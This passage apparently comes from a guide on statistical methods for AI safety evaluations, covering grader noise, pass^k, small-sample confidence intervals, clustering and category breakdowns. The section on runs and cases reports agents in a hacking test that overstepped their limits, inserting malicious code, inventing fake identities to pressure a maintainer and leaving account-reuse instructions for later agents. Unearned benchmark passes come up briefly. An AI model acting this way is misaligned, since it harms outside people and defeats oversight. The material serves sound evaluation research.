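
When two runs of a case get different labels, the system may have behaved differently, or the grader may have labelled similar behaviour differently. Inconsistent grading is unlikely in SWE-Bench-Verified, which uses automated tests, but quite plausible for Larsen's labels, which came from language models.

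Larsen had two models grade the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, 32% of requests changed label at least once, compared with 27.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 4.7-point gap comes entirely from the graders.

The graders' labels also gave different amounts of harm. On 35,005 responses from two of the models, the labels matched 89.1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 940 responses as fully compliant that Llama 3.1 70B had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only six times. As a result, the share of fully compliant responses was 8.3% by Haiku's labels and 5.6% by Llama's. Extra runs would not close that gap, because each grader would apply the same standard to every new response. An interval calculated from either grader's labels does not account for it.

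When Larsen kept only the responses on which both graders agreed, the share of requests with a changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating this 9.3-point drop as the graders' contribution to the changes. The graders may share some errors, which the filter keeps, and they tend to disagree on borderline responses, so the filter also removes real changes in the model's behaviour.

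Identical responses allow a cleaner check, because any difference in their labels must come from the grader. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 643 of the requests, and the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was inconsistent on only 1 of these. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 requests, and the grader was inconsistent on 9 of these, or 5.8%. The grader alone therefore produced at least 9 of the 81 label changes that Larsen counted for Qwen under greedy decoding. The grader ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed.

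The invented team could separate these effects with three inexpensive checks on its stored data:

- **Grade the same responses again with the same grader.** Any change in the labels comes from the grader's own randomness, since the responses are fixed.
- **Grade them with a second grader, preferably a person for a sample.** If one grader finds more unsafe outcomes overall, the report should give both rates.
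- **Run the cases again and grade the new responses.** The labels now vary because of both the assistant and the grader, so the team can compare the amount of change with what regrading alone produced.

### pass@k and pass^k

With several runs per case, a team can report more than an average. Two common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a case succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. Researchers use pass@k when a person can check several attempts and keep the best one, and pass^k when a user needs the system to work every time.

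In a safety benchmark, a success is normally a safe outcome, so pass^k is the chance of k safe outcomes in a row. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one unsafe outcome in k attempts. For k = 5, the two invented systems look like this:

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on a single attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5: safe at least once in five | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5: safe all five times | 80% | 33% |
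| Unsafe at least once in five | 20% | 67% |

Reporting pass@5 would make system B look almost perfect, because pass@5 requires only one safe attempt out of five. An assistant that deletes a user's files on four attempts and behaves well on the fifth would pass. A claim that a system is dependably safe needs pass^k. Many tests of resistance to attack instead count a successful attack as a success. In those tests, pass@k is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts, which equals 1 − pass^k for safe outcomes. A report should therefore state what it counts as a success.

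Real systems lie between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview resolved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. A system like A would have scored 34.4% on all three measures, and one like B would have scored 34.4%, 88% and 0.5%. On *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on office software, taking the best of three attempts raised scores by about 8 points on average across four models. The gain varied a lot between models, which a single score would have hidden.

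To estimate pass^k for a case with m runs, c of them safe, the standard method counts how many of the possible groups of k runs are entirely safe:

pass^k for one case = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. With ten runs, eight of them safe, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 contain only safe runs, so the estimate is 22%. Milletarì and Kundu show that the obvious shortcut, raising the observed safe rate to the power k, gives estimates that are too high on average. In this example it gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. To see why the shortcut is biased, suppose a case has a true safe rate of 50%, so the chance that two runs are both safe is 25%. A team that runs the case twice will see no safe outcomes 25% of the time, one 50% of the time and two 25% of the time. The shortcut gives estimates of 0%, 25% and 100% respectively, with a weighted average of 37.5%. The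 counting method gives 0%, 0% and 100%, with the correct weighted average of 25%.

The team must calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results. Calculating it from the overall rate would give 33% for both invented systems, but the correct figure for A is 80%. Because pass^k must be calculated case by case, a report based on one run per case can't include it for any k above 1.

The right measure depends on how people will use the system. If each of 1,000 users faces one of these situations once, the expected number of harmful outcomes is 1,000 times the average rate, for A and B alike. If one user repeats a task every day, or an attacker can keep trying, the chance of at least one failure matters more, and k should match the number of attempts. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request had at least one fully compliant response out of 20. For half of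 these, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average. The 454 exclude combinations that could produce full compliance but didn't in 20 responses, which is the usual result when the chance is 1%.

A large k can hide real improvement. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on 507 business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of five areas, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in 20 attempts barely changed. Similarly, if a safeguard cut the chance of harm on each attempt from 50% to 25%, the chance of at least one harmful outcome in 20 attempts would only fall from almost 100% to 99.7%. It makes sense to report the average rate beside the figure for repeated attempts.

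These calculations assume that runs of the same case are independent. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal may do better than pass^k suggests. A single event, such as a change to the model provider's servers, can also affect several runs. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent runs would, especially for agents. Accounting for this extra variation hardly changed the ranking of the agents they studied, but it showed that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty. If a team runs every case five times in one afternoon, the results may reflect only how the system behaved that afternoon. Spreading the runs over several days requires no additional runs, and dated records let the team check whether the rate changed.

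## Putting an interval on a rate from few cases

The range of 12% to 28% for the invented team's 18 unsafe outcomes in 96 runs comes from a method that suits small counts. The simpler formula usually taught in introductory textbooks gives almost the same range for 96 runs, but for a category of 12 it can give a range that extends below 0% or above 100%.

### The textbook interval

If x of n runs end unsafely, the observed rate p̂ is x/n, and the textbook 95% interval is:

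p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. The square root is the standard error, and the 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The central limit theorem justifies using a bell curve, but only for averages of many independent results.

For 18 unsafe outcomes in 96 runs, the formula gives an interval of 11% to 27%. Category A had no unsafe outcomes in 12 runs, so p̂ and the standard error are both zero and the interval is 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval would mean 12 safe runs prove that the assistant never misbehaves in this way. Categories B to E have one or two unsafe outcomes each, and their intervals start below zero, which is impossible for a rate, so only three of the eight categories get an interval that makes sense.

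An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true rate. Here it should be 95%. Suppose the assistant's true unsafe rate in some category is 5%. Twelve runs will then all be safe 54% of the time, and in those cases the textbook interval will be 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Its coverage is therefore about 46%.

### Three intervals for small counts

The textbook formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true rate p, calculates the standard error from p, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the highest and lowest p that pass gives the formula below, where z is 1.96:

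[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For category H, with 5 unsafe outcomes in 12 runs, p̂ is 0.417 and z²/2n is 0.160. The centre of the interval is (0.417 + 0.160)/1.320, or 43.7%, and the interval extends 24.4 points either way, from 19% to 68%. When no outcomes are unsafe, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 24% for 12 runs.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper end is the true rate at which the chance of x or fewer unsafe outcomes is 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which the chance of x or more is 2.5%. Let B(q; a, b) be the q quantile of the Beta(a, b) distribution. The interval runs from B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x), with a lower end of zero if x is zero. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate.

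The third interval is Bayesian. With the same uniform prior as before, Beta(1, 1), the posterior is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), and the interval contains the middle 95% of that distribution. A spreadsheet or statistics package can calculate all three intervals.

| Method | 18 of 96 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 11% to 27% | 14% to 70% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 12% to 28% | 19% to 68% | 0% to 24% |
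| Clopper-Pearson | 12% to 28% | 15% to 72% | 0% to 26% |
| Beta posterior | 12% to 28% | 19% to 68% | 0.2% to 25% |

The last three methods give very similar intervals, so avoiding the first matters much more than choosing among the others. Each interval applies to a single category, with no adjustment for looking at all eight.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes Agresti and Coull's shortcut for working by hand, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then uses the textbook formula. Category A becomes 2 of 16, and its interval no longer has zero width. The upper end is 29%, though the lower end is negative.

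Recent benchmark papers mostly use the Wilson interval. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of models that control robots, prefers it to Clopper-Pearson because it is narrower and still stable near 0% and 100%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for evaluating AI agents and describes its coverage as close to the target with as few as three runs.

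That is true on average, but not for every true rate. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 1.4% and the team runs 12 cases. With one unsafe outcome, the Wilson interval starts at 1.5%, just above the true rate. The interval therefore includes the true rate only when all 12 outcomes are safe, which happens 84% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one unsafe outcome starts at 0.2% and includes the true rate. Low rates are common in safety work, so a team that needs guaranteed 95% coverage should use the Clopper-Pearson interval, even though it is wider.

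Whichever method a team uses, n must be the number of outcomes used to calculate the rate. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives Wilson intervals for unsafe rates with one response per prompt. For the unsafe rate among answered prompts, n is the number of answers. If the model refused some prompts, using the total number of prompts instead would make the interval too narrow.

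### What zero failures permit

If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 5% threshold. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this limit is close to 3/n. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

| Safe runs, with no unsafe ones | Exact limit | Rule of three |
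|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 96 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For 12 runs, this limit is 22%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 26%. The limit is lower because it is one-sided and allows a 5% chance of error in one direction, whereas the two-sided interval allows 2.5% in each direction. Either is acceptable if the report names it, but a team that gives two-sided intervals for its other categories should use 26% for category A.

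The team can therefore write "no unsafe behaviour observed in 12 runs (95% interval 0% to 26%)", but it can't conclude that the assistant doesn't misbehave in this way, or even that category A is safer than the rest. An assistant with the overall unsafe rate of 18.75% would show no unsafe behaviour in 12 runs about 8% of the time.

Strong claims need many more runs. To put the one-sided limit below 1%, a team needs 299 safe runs and no unsafe ones, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The system must also be considerably safer than the limit to be likely to pass. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

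### Testing the intervals on simulated data

*Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares these methods on simulated data, for which the true success rates are known, and argues against using the central limit theorem for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each rate they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), or 80,000 sets in all. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

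On small sets, the textbook and bootstrap intervals both fell well short of their stated coverage. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws results at random from the observed ones, so it can't fix the problem of zero failures. Redrawing from twelve safe outcomes always gives twelve safe outcomes. Wilson and Bayesian intervals were close to their stated coverage at every size, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. By 100 cases, all the methods were approaching their stated coverage.

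The paper shows these results as curves, but the design is simple enough to calculate the coverage directly. When all true rates are equally likely, so are all possible counts of successes. With three cases, half of all results are therefore 0 of 3 or 3 of 3, for which the textbook interval has zero width and always misses. For 95% intervals, the calculation gives:

| Method | Coverage with 3 cases | Coverage with 10 cases |
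|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Wald) | 50% | 77% |
| Wilson | 96% | 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99% | 98% |
| Beta posterior | 95% | 95% |

The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide in small sets, which is a safer error in a safety report than making them too narrow, and the effect faded quickly as the number of cases grew.

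Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian intervals for comparing two models. For the comparison, a program draws a few thousand pairs of rates from the two models' beta distributions, subtracts one rate from the other in each pair and reports the middle 95% of the differences. They accept that textbook methods are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse on large sets and much better on small ones.

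*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating standard errors with the textbook formula, which is based on the central limit theorem, and printing each one in brackets beneath its score, along with the number of questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic considers the bootstrap unnecessary in ordinary cases because the theorem applies to any test with "a large number of questions".

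That condition removes most of the disagreement. With 188 unsafe outcomes in 1,000 runs, the textbook interval is 16.4% to 21.2% and the Wilson interval is 16.5% to 21.3%. Both papers also treat the questions as a sample from a wider population, adjust for groups of related questions and compare models question by question. They disagree about the small, specialised tests that Bowyer and colleagues had in mind, and on those tests the simulations support Bowyer and colleagues.

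When failures are rare, the number of unsafe outcomes matters more than the number of runs, so neither "large" nor "a few hundred" is a safe threshold. Even with 1,000 runs, the textbook interval has zero width if there are no unsafe outcomes and extends below zero if there are two. A common rule of thumb is to use the textbook formula only with at least ten safe and ten unsafe outcomes, which the invented team has overall but not in any category.

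### Ten runs of a hacking test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its simulated 32-step attack on a company network "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to show that Mythos Preview is twice as successful.

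The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5 and 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small counts. It takes the nine successes in the 20 runs as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the models at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. This would happen about 37% of the time, so the data are quite compatible with two equally capable models.

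The results are also compatible with a large difference. With uniform priors, there is about a 90% probability that Mythos Preview's true completion rate is higher. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues note that it corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with priors weighted heavily against finding a difference. A fair report would give both counts and say that Mythos Preview probably does better, by an unknown amount.

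With ten runs, one run changes the rate by ten percentage points. The Decoder, a news site, reported AISI's earlier result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The Wilson interval for 2 of 10 is 6% to 51%, so the two reports are consistent. Without the counts, the change from 20% to 30% would look like a 50% improvement.

A single completed run shows that a model can complete the attack under the test's conditions, so the 6 of 10 result establishes this without any comparison. AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete its second network, in 3 of 10 runs. The intervals matter for judging how reliably a model succeeds or which model is better.

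Some papers decide such comparisons by checking whether the two intervals overlap, and *Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, recommends declaring a winner only when they don't. This rule is simple and guards against false alarms, but it misses real differences. If the unprotected assistant in the invented team's test had produced 34 unsafe outcomes in 96 runs, its Wilson interval would be 27% to 45%, which slightly overlaps the protected assistant's 12% to 28%. But the interval for the difference between the two rates, 4 to 29 points, would exclude zero. An interval for the difference is a better guide because the two rates are unlikely to both have large chance errors in opposite directions.

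### Runs and cases that belong together

All the formulas so far assume independent outcomes. Counting several events from one run as separate results is an extreme violation of that assumption. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking test in which agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models.

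Agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The run is the natural unit because each run starts a new agent that either oversteps or doesn't. The 19 actions are not independent, because an agent that has created one fake identity is much more likely to create another. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, which overstates the share of runs that went wrong.

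Even this figure mixes models that behaved very differently. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which must have produced the remaining nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Wilson interval for the share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% to 15% |
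| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The overall 8.2% would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence about any one of them. If the 44 runs were divided about equally, each model had roughly nine, and nine safe runs give a one-sided upper limit of 28%.

These intervals are still too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions arose mainly from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent". A number of runs were also affected by a faulty task prompt that made the intended solution seem impossible. If one unusual run set off several others, the nine runs of Mythos 5 provide less information than nine separate decisions to overstep. No standard formula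 can be used to calculate how much less without a record of which runs influenced which.

Test cases often form groups, or clusters, in a more ordinary way. Suppose the invented team wrote 24 basic situations and made four versions of each by changing names and details. An assistant that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the others, so 96 such cases tell the team less than 96 unrelated ones. For clusters of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

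design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. If it is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 96 cases give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the 18.75% rate widens from 12–28% to about 9–34%. Repeated runs of one test case also form a cluster.

Miller gives a formula that needs no estimate of ρ. For each cluster, the analyst subtracts the overall average from every score and adds up the results. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared cluster totals, divided by the number of questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the formula raised the standard error for one of Anthropic's models from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in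 ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

This correction needs many clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with five questions per cluster and between 2 and 60 clusters, and found that Miller's intervals were too narrow when there were few clusters. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore clusters, also had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every number of clusters tested. The invented team, with 24 clusters, would do better to use such a model. Bowyer and colleagues supply a short program for it.

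### Two systems on the same cases

Clusters make intervals wider, but a similar kind of dependence can make a comparison more precise. If the invented team runs both versions of its assistant on the same 96 cases, it can compare them case by case. Suppose the unprotected assistant behaves unsafely in 34 and the outcomes pair up like this:

| | Protected: unsafe | Protected: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected: unsafe | 14 | 20 |
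| Unprotected: safe | 4 | 58 |

The 72 cases on which the versions agree don't affect the gap. It comes entirely from the other 24, where the safeguards apparently prevented 20 unsafe outcomes and 4 new ones appeared. The gap is (20 − 4)/96, or 16.7 points, as before. If d is the number of cases on which the versions differ and g is the difference between the two counts, the standard error is:

√(d − g²/n) / n

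With d = 24, g = 16 and n = 96, the standard error is 4.8 points, compared with 6.3 when the team treats the two sets of runs as unrelated. The 95% interval for the gap narrows from 4–29 points to about 7–26 points.

Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs. The reduction is larger when the two systems tend to fail on the same cases. In the example, the correlation between their outcomes is 0.43. Pairing would not narrow the interval if the correlation were zero, and would widen it if the correlation were negative. Pairing also requires the outcome of every case for both systems. Two published percentages are not enough, so a team comparing its results with another group's paper usually has to use the less precise method.

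The number of cases on which the systems differ limits what a paired comparison can show. If they differ on only five cases and all five favour the same system, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided 6% of the time, so at least six such cases are needed to meet the usual 5% standard. Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired version of the textbook interval was also too narrow for small sets, and they again recommend a Bayesian version.

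### Choosing the number of cases

A team can calculate before it writes any cases how many it needs to detect a given difference. For two rates p₁ and p₂, measured on separate sets of independent cases, the number for each system is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 30% rate takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 cases per system.

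| Unsafe rates to separate | Cases per system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. The last row shows that proving an improvement in a system that is already fairly safe takes many cases, even when the improvement halves the number of failures. Twelve cases per system can reliably separate a rate of 20% only from one of about 70% or more. Telling AISI's two models apart would take about 40 runs each if their true completion rates were 30% and 60%.

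Comparing two systems requires fewer cases if both run on the same ones. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.4, distinguishing a 20% rate from a 30% rate requires about 175 shared cases, instead of 290 for each system. A team rarely knows the correlation in advance but can estimate it from an earlier test or a small pilot.

Miller uses a more general version of the formula to suggest that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. In the worked example behind this advice, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference with 80% power, assuming no randomness in scores from one answer to the next. With the amount of randomness Miller assumes in a later example, and one answer per question, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

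A team may not be able to get a thousand cases when experts have to write each one. Miller's formula can also give the smallest difference that a fixed number of cases can reliably detect. With 96 separate cases per system and rates near 20% to 40%, that difference is about 18 percentage points. A team that expects its safeguards to make a difference of five points would then know that the test is very unlikely to detect it, and could pay for more cases or report the rate without a comparison.

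### Errors that no interval includes

Every method above assumes the grader's verdicts are correct. Suppose the invented team's grader misses 10% of unsafe outcomes and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If the assistant's true unsafe rate were 1%, the measured rate would average 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, and most of the unsafe verdicts would be wrong. With 10,000 cases, the team would get a narrow interval around 6%, far from the true 1%.

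If the team knows the grader's two error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the reported 18.75%, this gives (0.1875 − 0.05)/0.85, or 16.2%. The error rates also need intervals, because the team estimates them by having people check some of the verdicts. If people checked 50 safe verdicts from an earlier test and found none wrong, up to 5.8% of such verdicts could still be wrong by the one-sided limit. The grader marked 78 outcomes safe in the invented test, so an error rate of 5.8% would mean four or five missed failures.

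A grader can also apply its rule correctly and still count the wrong thing, such as a pass the agent didn't earn. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) is about tasks with such passes, and it gives Wilson intervals for its rates, partly because many are close to zero. But an interval around an agent's pass rate doesn't separate earned passes from unearned ones, so someone has to read the run records to find the unearned ones.

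The choice of cases can cause an equally large error, and adding cases from the same source doesn't reduce it. If all 96 of the invented team's cases are in English, another thousand in English would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the rate in other languages.

The same limit applies to the 11% to 35% range for Mythos 5. AISI switched off the developers' filters against misuse, gave the agents open internet access, and did not specifically tell them to avoid deceiving people. The public can't use the model in that configuration, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

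## Reporting results by category

The invented team's breakdown ranges from 0.0% for category A to 41.7% for category H. Eight categories with the same true rate would often produce a table like this one, so it is weak evidence that the assistant handles some kinds of harm better than others.

### How far equal categories spread by chance

Suppose the assistant has an 18.75% chance of an unsafe outcome in each of eight categories, and each category is run twelve times. The chance that all twelve runs in a given category are safe is 0.8125¹², or 8.3%. The chance that at least one category has no unsafe outcomes is 1 − 0.917⁸, or about 50%, and the chance that at least one has five or more is about 38%. On average, the lowest observed unsafe rate among the eight categories would be about 5% and the highest about 36%.

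A chi-squared test compares all eight categories at once. If they have the same underlying rate, each should have about 12 × 0.1875 = 2.25 unsafe outcomes. The test squares the difference between each category's count and 2.25, adds up the squares and divides by the variance of a single count, which is 12 × 0.1875 × 0.8125, or 1.83. The squares add up to 19.5, so the result is 10.7. The test has seven degrees of freedom, because the total and any seven counts determine the eighth. Equal rates would give a result at least this large about 15% of the time, though this figure is rough because the expected counts are so small.

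This doesn't show that the categories are equal, because twelve cases per category are too few to tell whether they differ. If four categories had a true rate of 10% and the other four 27.5%, the test would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about three times in ten.

When categories differ in size, their ranking by unsafe rate partly reflects sample size, because the smallest categories tend to fill both ends. If the true rate is 18.75%, the standard error is 11.3 percentage points with 12 cases and 5.6 with 48. The chance of observing a rate of one third or more is 17% with 12 cases and about 1% with 48. A category of 12 has a one in 12 chance of showing no unsafe outcomes, compared with about one in 21,000 for a category of 48.

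### Picking the worst category after seeing the data

The team picked categories A and H because they had the largest gap of the 28 possible pairs. Fisher's exact test on these two alone gives a probability of about 4%, which many reports would call significant, but that would be right only if the team had chosen the pair before running anything. Among eight equal categories, the best and worst differ by five or more outcomes about 23% of the time.

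Software for evaluation statistics may not help with this comparison. Two categories of one benchmark are always unpaired samples, because they contain different cases. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats package, recommends no interval for the difference between two unpaired samples and describes such designs as uncommon in AI evaluation.

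Retesting only the worst category can make a useless repair look successful, just as retesting only the failed cases can. If all eight categories have a true failure rate of 18.75%, the worst category's measured rate will fall, on average, from 36% in the first test to 18.75% on 12 new cases.

Thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose the company investigates any category with an unsafe rate of 25% or more, which is at least three unsafe outcomes in 12 cases. An assistant with a true unsafe rate of 18.75% in every category would trigger at least one investigation 98% of the time.

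### Larsen's breakdown by type of harm

In a study of changing refusals, Larsen sorted 876 harmful requests into 12 categories and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared the most common label. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method.

| Category | Requests | Unstable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
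| Self-harm | 15 | 0 (0%) | 0% to 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 6 (20%) | 8% to 39% |
| Hacking | 118 | 26 (22%) | 15% to 31% |
| Copyright | 112 | 100 (89%) | 82% to 94% |

Larsen describes self-harm requests as the most stable and suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on them. That may be true, but self-harm is the smallest of these four categories, and the interval for its share of unstable requests includes the 20% for misinformation. If the two categories had the same underlying rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 16% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. Larsen reports that 14.3% of all requests were unstable for Llama 3.1 8B. Even at that rate, 15 requests would all be stable about one time in ten.

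The copyright category, by contrast, has over a hundred requests, and its interval is so far from the others that chance can't explain the gap.

The data had no category labels, so Larsen assigned the categories after the experiment by searching the requests for keywords. This could bias the comparison, because Larsen found that requests with obviously harmful words were slightly more stable. A keyword search for self-harm finds requests that use explicit words, so the category may be stable because of its wording rather than its subject. Self-harm requests with vaguer wording could be among the 292 that matched no specific category.

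The published totals also don't quite match. The four categories imply 132 unstable requests, but 14.3% of 876 is about 125, and every other overall figure in the paper is lower. Larsen doesn't name the model or grader behind the breakdown, so it may use different data from the totals. Larsen presents the whole analysis as exploratory, so the self-harm result is best read as a hypothesis for later tests.

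### Partial pooling

If the categories are neither clearly equal nor clearly different, the team doesn't have to choose between eight separate rates and one overall rate. Partial pooling estimates each category's rate partly from its own cases and partly from all the categories together. For a category with x unsafe outcomes in n cases, the estimate is:

pooled rate = (x + m × P) / (n + m)

Here P is the overall rate and m is the pooling weight, the number of imaginary cases added to each category at the overall rate. With a weight of 20, the team adds 20 cases with 20 × 0.1875 = 3.75 unsafe outcomes to each category. Category A becomes 3.75 out of 32, or 12%, and category H becomes 8.75 out of 32, or 27%.

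| Category | Unsafe of 12 | Separate rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 12% |
| B, C | 1 | 8% | 15% |
| D, E | 2 | 17% | 18% |
| F | 3 | 25% | 21% |
| G | 4 | 33% | 24% |
| H | 5 | 42% | 27% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier Beta(7, 13) prior, but the imaginary cases now come from the team's own results instead of a guess, so the average stays at 18.75%.

Pooled rates usually predict new results better than separate rates do. If the team wrote 12 new cases for category H, the separate rate would predict five unsafe outcomes and the pooled rate about 3.3. The pooled prediction is lower because it adjusts for the luck that helped put category H at the bottom of the table.

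The team can estimate the weight from the spread of the categories. If all categories share one rate, the chi-squared result divided by its degrees of freedom averages 1. If the true rates vary as a weight of m implies, it averages about 1 + (n − 1)/(m + 1). The invented data give 10.7/7, or 1.52, so 11/(m + 1) is 0.52 and m is about 20. At that weight, true rates typically differ from the average by about 8.5 points. Buran and Čadek's model of agent benchmarks includes a similar number, which describes how much more results vary than they would if runs were independent.

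This estimate is very fragile because there are only eight categories, all small. If just two of the 96 outcomes had been different, with one more unsafe in category A and one fewer in category H, the total would still be 18, but the ratio would fall from 1.52 to 0.90. That is less spread than categories with equal underlying rates would show on average, so the estimated weight would be infinite. Partial pooling would become complete pooling, and every category would get 18.75%. A rough 95% range for the weight starts at about one case and has no upper limit.

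Pooling can also hide a category that really is different. Suppose Larsen's data had contained only 12 copyright requests, 11 of them unstable. Pooling with a weight of 20 towards the overall rate of 14.3% would have lowered the copyright rate from 92% to 43%. With the actual 112 requests, the same weight would lower it only from 89% to 78%.

The method assumes that, before seeing the results, nobody had a reason to expect one category to be worse than another. Copyright fails this condition because people disagree about whether reproducing a text is harmful, while few would dispute that instructions for hacking are. A team that expects a category to behave differently should leave it out of the pool. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which tests one system on a small budget, uses a more flexible mixture of several beta distributions. A mixture can represent one group of low rates and another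 of high rates, so an extreme rate moves towards similar rates instead of towards the middle. But eight categories would give little information about how many groups there are.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

A hierarchical model simultaneously estimates the overall rate, each category's rate and the spread between categories. The UK's AI Security Institute has published one such system for AI tests. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It belongs to the same family as NIST's mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of individual questions.

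HiBayES works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a rate must stay between 0% and 100%, while log-odds can take any value. In its simplest example, the log-odds of each category come from a bell curve with an unknown centre and spread (σ). A small σ means the categories are similar, so the model pools them strongly. The user must supply a prior for σ.

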